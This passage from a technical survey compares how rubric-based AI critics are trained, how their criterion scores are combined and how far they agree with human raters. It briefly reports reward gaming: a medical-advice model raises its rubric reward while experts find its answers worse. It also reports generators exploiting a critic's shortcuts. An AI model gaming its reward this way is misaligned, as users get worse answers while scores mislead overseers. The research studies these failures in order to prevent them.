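| "Yes" and "No" probabilities | 0.766 | 0.713 | 0.449 | 0.520 |
| Classifier on activations | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 0.828 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the written verdicts, but the classifier did slightly better without it. The original model's activations evidently contained much of the necessary information, but its written verdicts didn't reflect it. For the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning even worsened the written verdicts on the general test, from 0.888 to 0.846.

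The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. The training examples showed a whole rubric with a list of verdicts, but the tests presented one criterion at a time. The training sets were also small, with 417 general questions and 1,000 science questions. Still, a developer who only needs numbers for a filter has good reason to try a classifier first. A classifier doesn't produce written justifications, which help developers work out why the filter is discarding good letters.

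### WritingBench's recipe

Wu and colleagues trained their critic from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct using only the next-token loss. The inputs came from WritingBench itself, which has 1,000 requests with five criteria each. About 40 models wrote responses, ranging from the leading models of the time down to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which presumably supplied many of the low-scoring ones. Claude 3.7 scored each response from 1 to 10 on one criterion at a time and wrote a justification for each score. The researchers chose Claude 3.7 because its scores agreed better with human ratings.

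Removing failed scorings left about 155,000 instances, an average of 31 per criterion. The training run was small by 2026 standards, with three epochs (passes through the data) on 16 A100 graphics processors. The learning rate was 7 × 10⁻⁶, and the batch size was 64, which gives roughly 7,300 updates.

The main weakness of this training is that it uses WritingBench's own requests and criteria. By the end of training, the critic had processed each criterion about 93 times. Its training data also included responses from the models it would later rank. Testing its accuracy on WritingBench requests therefore cannot show how well it handles criteria it was not trained on.

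A critic used as a filter has to apply new criteria. The requests in the filtering experiment were not in the benchmark and came with their own criteria. They resembled the training data, though, because Wu and colleagues generated them from the same 100 subdomains with the first steps of the same procedure. That makes a collapse as large as the first Prometheus's unlikely, but only a test on held-out criteria could measure the loss, such as the one in *When Rubrics Change*, which uses separate sets of rubrics for training and evaluation.

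Claude 3.7 wrote the criteria and supplied the scores used to train the critic. The critic then ranked Claude 3.7's two versions first and second, with averages of 7.91 and 7.85. They may well have been the best writers on the list, but if Claude favours its own style, the critic has learned to favour it too, and any filter built on the critic will do the same.

The published account of this critic has two versions that are easy to confuse. In the earlier one, Wu and colleagues used 50,000 instances, or about eight per criterion, and a benchmark of 1,239 requests. Both versions used the same starting model, learning rate and number of epochs.

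The scores from the two critics are not interchangeable. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 7.43 with the earlier critic and 5.64 with the later one, while DeepSeek-R1 went from 8.55 to 7.70. The set of requests also changed, so the change of critic may not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a filter with a cut-off of 7 would accept an average Qwen response in the earlier set-up and reject one in the later set-up.

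### Rewarding the right verdict

CompassJudger-2 attacks the problem that the verdict is a tiny part of the next-token loss. It is a generative reward model, one that writes its verdict as text, and it mainly chooses between two responses. Its developers started from a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. They then showed that if every training judgment ends in the correct verdict, the reward amounts to an extra penalty on the verdict token. The form that worked best was a margin loss:

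$$L_{\text{margin}} = \max\big(0,\; \gamma - \log p(v^*) + \log p(v^-)\big)$$

Here $v^*$ is the correct verdict, $v^-$ is a wrong one, and the margin γ is 10. The penalty disappears only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as likely as the wrong one.

The choice of data mattered more than the margin loss. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 57.3 on four tests of judging. Fine-tuning on the full dataset without the margin loss raised the average to 69.9, and including the loss added another 2.2 points. Most of that gain came from one test, where the score rose by 5.8 points; on the other three it rose by 1.5 or less. Two alternative forms of the loss made almost no difference to the average.

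In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their model, Mix-GRM, by first fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 9,000 pairs of responses with reasoning written by DeepSeek-V3. For questions of taste, the reasoning covered several principles side by side. For questions with a right answer, it solved the problem before judging the responses. They then used full reinforcement learning on another 21,000 pairs that had labels but no reasoning.

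The second stage helped most on tasks with a right answer. Mix-GRM's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 78.7% on those tasks, and from 70.0% to 72.6% on preference tasks. A comparison model trained on ordinary, unstructured reasoning gained 4.2 points on tasks with a right answer and only 0.7 on preference tasks. Judging prose is much closer to a preference task, so developers of writing critics can expect the smaller gain.

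Mix-GRM also keeps synthetic reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict, which is usually discarded. The researchers report that training on all the reasoning produced a better model than training only on reasoning whose verdict matched the human label, but they give no figures for this comparison.

This is compatible with CompassJudger-2, which reports that judging got considerably worse without the data its developers had checked against labels. The experiment removed those examples entirely and didn't put the rejected judgments back in, so it shows that the data were useful but not whether checking them helped.

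Checking verdicts could plausibly hurt the critic. Wrong verdicts are more likely on difficult pairs, so the check removes those and leaves easy ones for training. It also lets through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict. Mix-GRM could tolerate some wrong verdicts in its first stage because reinforcement learning on human labels came afterwards. A critic like WritingBench's, which has no second stage, would keep the errors.

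Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts also has a flaw, which Li and colleagues set out to fix in EnGRICH. When the critic chooses between only two responses, a random guess is right half the time, and the reward then reinforces the critique that came before it, even if that critique was poor.

Their solution uses two helper models during training. One lists the key points that a good critique of the two responses should cover. It learned to do this from the 12,000 human critiques, which Qwen3.7-Max had converted into lists of points. The other helper checks the critic's text against the list and counts the points that are correct ($m$), missing ($u$) and misstated ($e$). The quality of the critique is then:

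$$F = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Suppose the list for two pool letters has five points, and the critique gets three right, omits one and misstates one. The omitted point adds 1 to the denominator and the misstated point adds 2, so F = 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67.

The critic's reward is −1 for an unusable format, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λF for a correct one, where λF is the reward for the critique and λ sets its weight. Even a good critique gets no reward if the verdict is wrong, because Li and colleagues wanted to prevent the critic from being rewarded for analysis that only sounds good.

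For pairs on which every attempt failed, they also had the critic revise one of its failed critiques, giving it the list of points and a note of which ones it had missed or misstated, but not the right answer. If the revision reached the correct verdict, it replaced the failed critique, so the group's rewards were no longer all equal.

With Gemma3-12B, the full method averaged 70.3% on the seven tests, compared with 67.4% for reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the verdict. When the researchers removed the reward for critique quality from the full method, the share of correct verdicts that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17.1% to 25.8%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing each critique with a human one. A filter doesn't pass the critiques on to the student, so it would benefit only from the more accurate verdicts.

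CompassJudger-2's margin loss, Mix-GRM and EnGRICH all rely on choices between two responses. Applying these methods to a critic that scores one response on one criterion would require trustworthy labels for individual criteria. These labels are harder to collect from people than preferences, which is partly why WritingBench took them from Claude.

### How small a critic can be

A smaller critic saves more money when used as a filter, but *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) reports a failure that should worry anyone who shrinks one. Its critic distinguishes a model's genuine reasoning from imitations written by a second model, the generator, which then trains against the critic's verdicts to write more convincing imitations. Unlike WritingBench's critic, this one has no criterion and doesn't score quality.

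Wang trained a critic at least as large as the generator, and stopped its training once it rated the genuine text at least 0.2 more probable than the imitation. Wang had first assumed that a small critic could judge a larger generator. The small critic learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It still did well on held-out pairs, but the generator could not learn from its judgments.

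A good score on held-out pairs can be misleading if the imitations in those pairs came from the same generator as those in training, because a shortcut that worked in training would also work on the test. For example, a critic might learn that imitations tend to open with a certain phrase. It would pass the test but be useless once the generator stopped using that phrase.

This is one researcher's remark, without figures, about a task that rewards the generator for exploiting the critic. Xie and colleagues, however, found that their 1.7-billion-parameter classifier worked slightly better as a training reward than a prompted 8-billion-parameter judge, so size alone evidently doesn't determine how well a critic works.

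WritingBench's critic is far smaller than DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model whose responses it filtered. It helps that the critic's training data included responses from DeepSeek-R1, and that DeepSeek-R1 was not trained to get high scores from the critic. That data would not include responses from a newer teacher, so a developer who switches to one should check the critic against human ratings of the new teacher's responses before using it to filter them.

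## From separate criterion scores to one number

After a critic scores the pool letter on five criteria, the filter must combine the scores into one number to compare with its cut-off. That number depends on the combining rule and on how the critic produced the scores. A critic can give true-or-false answers or ratings, write its explanation before or after the verdict, judge one criterion per call or all of them together, and score a text once or several times.

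### Mean, minimum or gate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, use the commonest rule, a weighted sum:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the response satisfies it and 0 if not. If ratings run from 0 to 10, $z_k$ is the rating divided by 10. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, which the denominator leaves out. Suppose a letter satisfies criteria with weights of 5, 5 and 2 and fails one with a weight of 3. It also offers a refund that the school never promised, which is a fault with a weight of −3. The letter scores (5 + 5 + 2 − 3) / 15 = 0.6. Without the refund it would score 0.8.

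With equal positive weights, the rule is a plain mean. Suppose a critic rates another letter 8 for length, 7 for the dates, 9 for naming the replacement pool, 4 for explaining building terms and 8 for acknowledging the inconvenience. The mean is 7.2 and the minimum is 4. If the filter keeps everything that scores 7 or more, the letter's fate depends on the rule:

| Rule | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
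| Plain mean | 7.2 | Kept |
| Weighted mean, building terms count double | 6.7 | Discarded |
| Minimum | 4 | Discarded |
| Mean, but zero if the dates score below 5 | 7.2 | Kept |
| Mean, but zero if building terms score below 5 | 0 | Discarded |

The last two rows are hard gates, which set the total to zero when a response fails an essential criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of software agents on banking tasks, does this when an agent fails any mandatory criterion. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) gives zero to a machining program that fails a collision check, however close the finished shape is to the reference.

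A gate's thresholds have to suit the scoring scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives an overall score of zero if one essential criterion gets less than half marks, or if two essential criteria get at least half but not full marks. On a ten-point scale, this rule would reject the letter above, which scored 7 and 9 on the dates and the replacement pool, if both criteria were essential. If the critic rarely gives a 10, the rule would leave almost nothing in the training set.

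Using the lowest criterion score as the overall score makes the result very sensitive to the critic's mistakes. If a true/false critic marks a satisfied criterion as true 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a letter that satisfies all five criteria passes only 59% of the time. With 12 criteria, that falls to 28%. The minimum also ranks a letter with five 7s above one with four 9s and a 6, which seems a poor way to find good prose.

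With a weighted sum, easy points can make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to give medical advice with a weighted sum as its reward. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the usual kind of rubric but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria not used in training. The model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

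The researchers then sorted the same criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only when the response met every criterion in it. The physicians' score was 34.9, which recovered about a third of the loss. The researchers also tried putting all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group. In about two-thirds of the sets of responses to a question, every response then received the same reward, so the model had little to learn from.

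Writing was an exception. The plain weighted sum raised its comparable score by 16.0 points, and the researchers don't know why. For a letter, I'm inclined to think a gate makes sense only for facts such as the dates.

Filtering is also less prone to this problem than reinforcement learning, because the teacher never receives the scores and so can't learn to raise them by satisfying the easiest criteria.

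Weighted sums also treat criteria as independent, so a letter that directs people to the wrong pool can still earn credit for clear directions. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the scores using a graph of which criteria depend on which.

### Why weights do less than expected

*From Structure to Validity* held the verdicts on each criterion fixed, varied only the weights and grouping, and found that no scheme brought a consistent improvement. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a benchmark's official weights with equal weights. The official weights ranked responses better in four of ten settings, worse in four and equally well in two.

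A criterion's influence on the total depends on its weight multiplied by the gap between the average scores of responses that satisfy it and those that don't. Suppose a critic scores letters on two criteria. On explaining building terms, letters that do so average 9 and the others average 3. On acknowledging the inconvenience, the averages are 7 and 6. With equal weights, the first criterion moves the total six times as much as the second.

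Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the gaps using the true labels, but the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of response groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching a small gap also enlarges the random errors in those scores. Capping extreme scores instead gave 77.2%. When capped scores were used as the reward for training a model to write, the model's score from WritingBench's critic rose from 43.3 to 52.2 on a scale of 10 to 100. With uncapped scores, it rose to 45.8.

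### Ratings, true/false verdicts and ties

Zhang and colleagues tested how the form of the judgments affects a model trained on them. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The model being trained wrote eight responses per question, and a prompted judge, either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B, scored them. In the standard set-up, the judge assessed one criterion per call, writing a critique and then a true/false verdict. The researchers changed one of these choices at a time.

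GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on two medical and two scientific tests, which gave 16 comparisons for each change. The researchers also examined the judgments directly, in eight combinations of model, judge and subject. They measured agreement with three stronger models, and checked whether the critique supported the verdict and whether the verdict stayed the same across repeated calls and under stricter or more lenient instructions. No people labelled the responses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those stronger models.

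| Change | Effect on the trained model | Effect on the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true/false | Better in 10 of 16 comparisons | More stable in 7 of 8 settings, but not consistently more accurate |
| Verdict before critique | Best of three options in 12 of 16, including two ties | Most accurate of the three in 5 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call | Better in only 6 of 16 | Less accurate in 7 of 8 |

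Ten out of 16 is weak evidence for ratings, as a fair coin lands heads at least that often 23% of the time. The difference between the judges is more informative. Ratings won seven of eight comparisons with GPT-OSS-20B and only three of eight with the smaller judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were less accurate than its true/false verdicts in all four settings. (The two accuracies are not strictly comparable, because a rating that is one point off still earns 0.9 of the credit.)

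Less accurate scores can be more useful than accurate ones if they break ties. Five true/false criteria with equal weights allow only six totals, so at least two of eight responses must tie. Five ratings from 0 to 10 allow 51 totals. Suppose a criterion requires a letter to explain all its building terms, and one letter explains all but one while another explains none. A true/false critic correctly fails both, so they tie on that criterion. A critic that rates them 7 and 2, when the right ratings are 8 and 1, makes two errors but puts the letters in the right order. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings.

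More ties don't always produce a worse model, though. When GPT-OSS-20B gave bare verdicts on Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers, 69.4% of pairs tied early in training, twice as many as in the standard set-up. The resulting model still did about as well as the others on both medical tests.

Fan and colleagues tested the effect of resolution more cleanly by calculating a continuous score from the probabilities a judge gave to "Yes" and "No", then reducing the same score to 1 or 0. With ties counted as errors, Mistral-7B ordered 93.5% of pairs correctly using the continuous scores and 74.1% using the binary ones. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B ordered 96.9% and 91.0% correctly.

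Tied scores also limit how selective a filter can be. If 60% of a pool satisfies all five true/false criteria, no cut-off can keep only the best half, so the filter has to choose at random among the texts with perfect scores.

A wider scale doesn't guarantee finer scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 requests on a scale from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs tied. Choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have brought. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't show, because when it compared pairs directly, it picked the better response in 78.5% of the pairs that its scores had tied but the reference labels had not.

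Zhang and colleagues used the scores as reinforcement learning rewards, so their training results are only indirect evidence about filtering. That kind of training compares responses to the same question, so a judge that is equally lenient towards all of them does little harm. If the same judge were used to filter data with a fixed cut-off, its leniency would let more bad responses through.

Their tests without training are closer to filtering. A judge read the whole rubric and picked the best of 4 to 40 responses from an unchanged model. The chosen responses scored higher than a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 candidates and 17.2 with 40. However, the final grader used the same rubrics as the judge, so these gains do not establish that the answers were better by an independent standard. The researchers did not compare ratings with true/false verdicts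 in this test.

### Explaining before or after the verdict

Putting the verdict before the critique helped most with the weaker judge. It gave the best or joint-best model in all eight comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but in only four of eight with GPT-OSS-20B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. In one science test, the trained model scored 0.302 when the critique came first, 0.340 with no critique and 0.346 when it came last, so most of the gain came from not having a critique before the verdict.

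Verdict-first judges also marked more criteria as satisfied than critique-first judges did. They correctly recognised more of the satisfied criteria but caught fewer failures, a tradeoff that is worse for a filter than for reinforcement learning.

Results for human preferences are similar. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had 12 prompted judges compare pairs of responses on five qualities, such as relevance and naturalness. Asking for reasons before the verdict lowered average macro-F1 by 1.5 points when each quality had its own call, but raised it by 1.4 points when all five shared a call. The average rose only because of three weak judges, which also returned more usable verdicts.

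Training may make judges more reliable when they reason before giving a verdict. In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to reason before giving yes-or-no verdicts and rewarded them for the quality of the reasoning. A 9-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on a set of human-checked verdicts rose by 12.9 points. They did not test whether a judge that gave its verdict first would have done better.

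### One criterion per call or all at once

A pool like WritingBench's needs 24,000 calls if each call covers all five criteria, instead of 120,000. Reinforcement learning needs far more calls. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) put the whole rubric in each call and still needed about a million calls for 12,519 medical questions. A separate call for each criterion would have multiplied that number by the number of criteria.

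The main argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the scores on others. *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found that GPT-4o did worse on every measure when it judged all criteria together. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, batching the criteria made the 3-billion-parameter judge more lenient, especially on those early and in the middle of the rubric. On Qwen3-1.7B's science answers, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

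Mikhailov and colleagues found no such advantage for separate calls. Separate and joint calls performed almost equally well without written reasons, and separate calls were 3.0 points worse with them. However, their judges compared two responses on five broad qualities, while Zhang and colleagues' judges checked one response against a detailed rubric, which is closer to what a critic does in a filter. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges using both separate and joint calls and reached the same conclusions either way. Separate calls are the safer choice for a small critic such as WritingBench's, but the savings may make joint calls worthwhile with a strong judge.

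### One sample or an average

A critic that samples its output can give the same letter a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) measured how much averaging repeated scores improves accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each of 1,753 requests from 1 to 10. It ranked the right response first 71.7% of the time with one score per response and 81.5% with the mean of eight. Eight scores cost five times as much as one, and most of the gain came with the first three. Averaging eight scores also reduced ties for first place from 20.4% to 4.5%. Lail and Markham counted every tie as an error, so a filter that broke ties at random would gain less from averaging.

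The smaller GPT-5.4 mini reached 79.2% with eight samples, for only 1.2 times the cost of a single score from the full model.

Developers who run their own critic can often get an average from one call. Instead of taking the most likely score, they weight every possible score by its probability:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s \, p(s)$$

Suppose the critic gives one letter a 50% chance of a 7, 40% of an 8 and 10% of a 9, and another letter a 50% chance of a 7, 40% of a 6 and 10% of a 5. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 7.6 and 6.4. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that averaging in this way usually beats taking a single score, although the best range of scores varied with the judge and the dataset.

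The method works less well when the critic writes a critique before scoring. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that once a judge has written out its reasoning, it often puts nearly all the probability on one score, so the average is close to the most likely score. Developers using such a critic would need to sample several critiques and average their scores.

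## How far critics agree with human raters and prompted judges

A critic whose scores run a little high or low can still work as a filter if it ranks texts roughly as people do. Wu and colleagues tested this agreement on 300 WritingBench requests covering all 100 subdomains. For each request, they drew responses from two different models at random. Five annotators with linguistic training chose the better response or called the two equal, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of each automatic scorer.

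| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o, prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list for all requests | 69% | 65% | – |
| One list per domain | 40% | 59% | – |
| Five criteria per request | 79% | 87% | 83% |

These figures come from the paper's first version. The later version, published at the NeurIPS conference, gives 84% for criteria written per request, 67% for the global list and 58% for the domain lists.

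The criteria mattered more than the scorer. Claude's agreement with annotators rose 22 points when it used criteria written for the request instead of the global list, while replacing Claude with the critic lowered agreement by only 4 points. With 300 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of four or five points, so the critic's place between the two prompted judges could be due to chance. Guessing would score below 50% because annotators could declare ties, so the 40% score may not be worse than guessing.

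### What the 83% can show

The human study can show that a 7-billion-parameter model learned to apply criteria almost as well as a much larger one, but not that the critic's scores are independent of the models whose scores it was trained on. Where Claude and the annotators disagree, a critic trained on Claude's scores will probably score more like Claude, so its agreement with Claude isn't separate evidence that Claude's scores are right.

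The pairs were also easier to judge than the responses a filter has to compare. The benchmark's 16 models had average scores from 4.97 to 8.55, so many random pairs would match a strong writer with a weak one. A filter chooses among responses from a single teacher, which differ much less. A critic that agrees with people on 83% of WritingBench's pairs could therefore do far worse at choosing among eight letters written by DeepSeek-R1.

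Another doubt is whether the critic received the full texts. Wu and colleagues capped its input at 2,048 tokens to keep its scores stable, but the average request was 1,546 tokens long and most models could write responses of up to about 3,000. If the cap covers the request and response together, the critic received only the beginning of many texts.

It is also unclear how close 83% is to the best possible result. The researchers acknowledge that annotators rely on personal taste when both responses are good, but they don't compare the 83% with how often annotators agree with each other.

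### Tests on single criteria

An overall preference can be right even when several of the scores it is based on are wrong, because the errors cancel out. More recent studies therefore test judges on one criterion at a time.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 yes-or-no questions about the work of software agents. For 1,615 of them, the judge reads a research report averaging 7,100 tokens, and for the other 843, it reads the record of a coding session averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labelled every question and agreed on 90.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence.

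| Balanced accuracy | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labellers | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Best judge | 94.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 89.4% (GPT-5.4) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judges were about as accurate as a careful person. The comparison slightly favours the people, because the final labels started from their answers. Among small models, Qwen3.5-9B did well on reports but scored 16 points lower on coding sessions, where the evidence for one criterion can be spread over dozens of steps. Llama-3.1-8B scored close to chance on reports.

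When the leading judges erred, they tended either to accept a response that met only part of a requirement or to add a condition that the criterion did not contain. The error sets of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped on average by only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, so a second judge from another company could catch many of the first one's errors. Asking the same judge again helps less, and most of the gain from repeated votes came within the first three to five.

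These results apply to clear criteria. The researchers removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous, depended on missing information or called for a subjective preference, and would have removed one such as "The letter has an appropriate tone".

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, by contrast, kept only disputed cases. Each of their 3,486 items tests whether a response follows a single instruction, such as to stay in a given role. Four judges first assessed all the criteria for a response in one call, and the researchers discarded every criterion on which the four agreed. The judges then reassessed the remaining criteria one by one. Those on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts, and the criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set.

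GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84.4% on the easy set and 56.0% on the hard one. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3, which had helped set the labels, scored highest at 84.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which Wu and colleagues trained their critic, scored only 65.2% on the easy set, so it would make a poor filter without further training.

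People checked 160 of the labels and agreed with 85.0% of them, for a kappa of 0.70, so some of the verdicts counted as judge errors must be correct. The scores also understate judges' accuracy on ordinary material, because the selection removed everything that was easy for them. On a separate human-labelled set, the four judges' verdicts were right 96.6% of the time when unanimous, but their majority verdicts on disputed cases were right only 69.5% of the time. A developer with the budget for a few hundred human labels would do well to collect them for the criteria on which the judges disagree.

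Pan and colleagues also found that, with a separate call for each criterion, having the judge give reasons before its verdict raised balanced accuracy by 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 6.7 points for GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues had found that a 3-billion-parameter judge produced better training rewards when the verdict came first. The two findings are compatible if reasoning before the verdict leads only weak judges to make mistakes.

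The choice of judge can also change the selection rate. Three judges scored the same responses by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with all the criteria in one call and no reasoning. GPT-5.1 judged 55% of the requirements satisfied, and GPT-4o 80%. Scoring each criterion in a separate call, with reasoning, narrowed the range to 62–74%. Even with that narrower range, a fixed cut-off could keep a very different share of the pool depending on the judge.

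### Judges that are stricter than experts

The lowest agreement with people comes from a study of research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to plan machine-learning research. A language model extracted each research goal from a published paper, along with ten criteria for a good plan. For 100 goals, three experts each compared a plan by the trained model with one by the original model, and marked which criteria each plan met. GPT-5-Thinking, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same plans.

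When most experts found that a plan failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they agreed only 22% to 49% of the time when most experts found the criterion satisfied. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.25.

The experts and the judges applied different standards. The experts generally passed a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The judges also had to check the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, on matters such as detail, justification and cost, and fail the criterion if they found any violation. For example, one criterion in the dataset requires a plan to decide when to stop revising a set of documents. An expert might pass a plan that proposes a stopping rule in one sentence, while a judge would fail it for lacking detail.

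A judge this strict can still be useful in a filter. The figures for Claude 4 Sonnet on the trained model's plans imply that the experts passed about 84 of every 100 criteria. Claude would pass about 29 of those 84 and fewer than one of the other 16, so the experts would agree with nearly all of its passes. However, it would also reject about 55 criteria that the experts passed. Keeping only plans that meet at least seven of their ten criteria would therefore leave very few, whereas keeping the highest-scoring half could work well, provided Claude is equally strict on all plans.

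A judge's strictness on criteria is a poor guide to how well it ranks whole plans. When the researchers asked the judges directly which of two plans was better, GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, even though it had agreed with them least on single criteria. Claude 4 Sonnet matched them 50.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.08. Experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their comparisons, so a judge could reach fairly high raw agreement by always picking that model's plan.

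The researchers also asked which plan was better in five respects. The judges matched the experts' majority 78% to 84% of the time on which plan better met the stated requirements, and 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out. But the experts heavily favoured the trained model on requirements, and after correction for chance the judges did no better there (kappa from −0.09 to 0.33) than on clarity (0.09 to 0.33). The question that would matter most for filtering research proposals is which plan would lead to better results. On that question, kappa was 0.41 for GPT-5-Thinking and close to zero for the other two judges.

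The three judges also agreed with one another more than with the experts. Across all the models in the study, kappa between pairs of judges averaged about 0.4 on individual criteria. Agreement among judges is therefore weak evidence that they agree with people, even when the judges come from three companies.

### Why the results differ so much

Two studies of answers that are easier to check report much better agreement. *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used the Brazilian model Sabiá-4 to turn the official answers to university entrance exams into yes-or-no criteria, and then to grade open-ended answers against them. On a sample of 200 verdicts, Sabiá-4 had a kappa of 0.69 with one human reviewer and 0.64 with another, while the two reviewers had a kappa of 0.82 with each other. When Sabiá-4 graded wrongly, it was usually too lenient.

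*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checked a prompted GPT-OSS-20B against human labels on 664 criteria for maths solutions. Two of the paper's authors supplied the labels.

| Material | Compared with | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths solutions | Two of the paper's authors | 89.3% | 0.76 |
| Exam answers | Each of two reviewers | 87.0–89.5% | 0.64–0.69 |
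| Research plans | Majority of three experts | 39–59% | 0.10–0.25 |

The material explains the bottom row better than weak judges do, since the judges of the research plans were among the strongest models of their time. An exam criterion might require an answer to mention that ATP supplies energy to a muscle, which a judge can check in the text. A criterion about whether an experiment rules out rival explanations leaves much more room for interpretation.

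Agreement also depends on who supplies the labels. RuVerBench used professional labellers who had passed a pilot test and received extra training, and they followed guidelines that the researchers revised to prevent repeated errors. Researchers who label data for their own judge probably share its understanding of the criteria. Santos and colleagues studied their judge's disagreements with human annotators and refined its prompt over several rounds. If the final sample included any of the same material, the judge's kappa would be too high. Goel and colleagues recruited outside experts, who brought their own idea of what counts as good enough.

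A developer can change some of this by rewording the instructions. In RuVerBench, a prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy on coding sessions by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, because it corrected Qwen's leniency and made Kimi too harsh. A developer therefore needs to recheck a prompt against human labels before using it with a different judge.

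People and models also disagree more about which response is better overall than about its individual qualities. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, specificity and correctness. Every comparison ran in both orders, because some judges favour whichever response comes first. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (This figure leaves out two judges with a severe order bias, and any comparison in which a judge changed its mind with the order.)

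In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which of two home-workout plans was better. All 19 rated one plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated the other more insightful. The judges agreed on these differences but weighted them differently.

Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 pairs on which the models had disagreed. They agreed on the better response 57.6% of the time, but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the result makes sense, because two teachers could easily agree that one letter about the pool is warmer and the other clearer, then disagree about which to send.

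This supports scoring one criterion at a time, but agreement varies by criterion. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness in 91.5% of comparisons but on factual accuracy in only 64.2%. The high average comes largely from qualities that are easy to see. A filter also has to combine the criteria eventually, and an unweighted average like WritingBench's reflects one set of priorities, which some readers don't share.

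### Trained and prompted scorers on unfamiliar tasks

In the best-known warning about trained judges, Huang and colleagues concluded in 2024 that fine-tuned judges were no general substitute for GPT-4, because they did worse than it on unfamiliar tests. Both the models that developers fine-tune as judges and the ones they prompt have improved a great deal since.

Cao and colleagues more recently compared the same models as judges before and after fine-tuning. They split each of their 17 data sources into a training part (75%) and a test part (25%). They fine-tuned four models with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small number of added parameters, using either 256 labelled pairs from each source or the whole training part.

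They also tried a method that leaves the model alone. The judge compares two responses on each attribute, and a simple statistical model learns from the labels how much each attribute should count:

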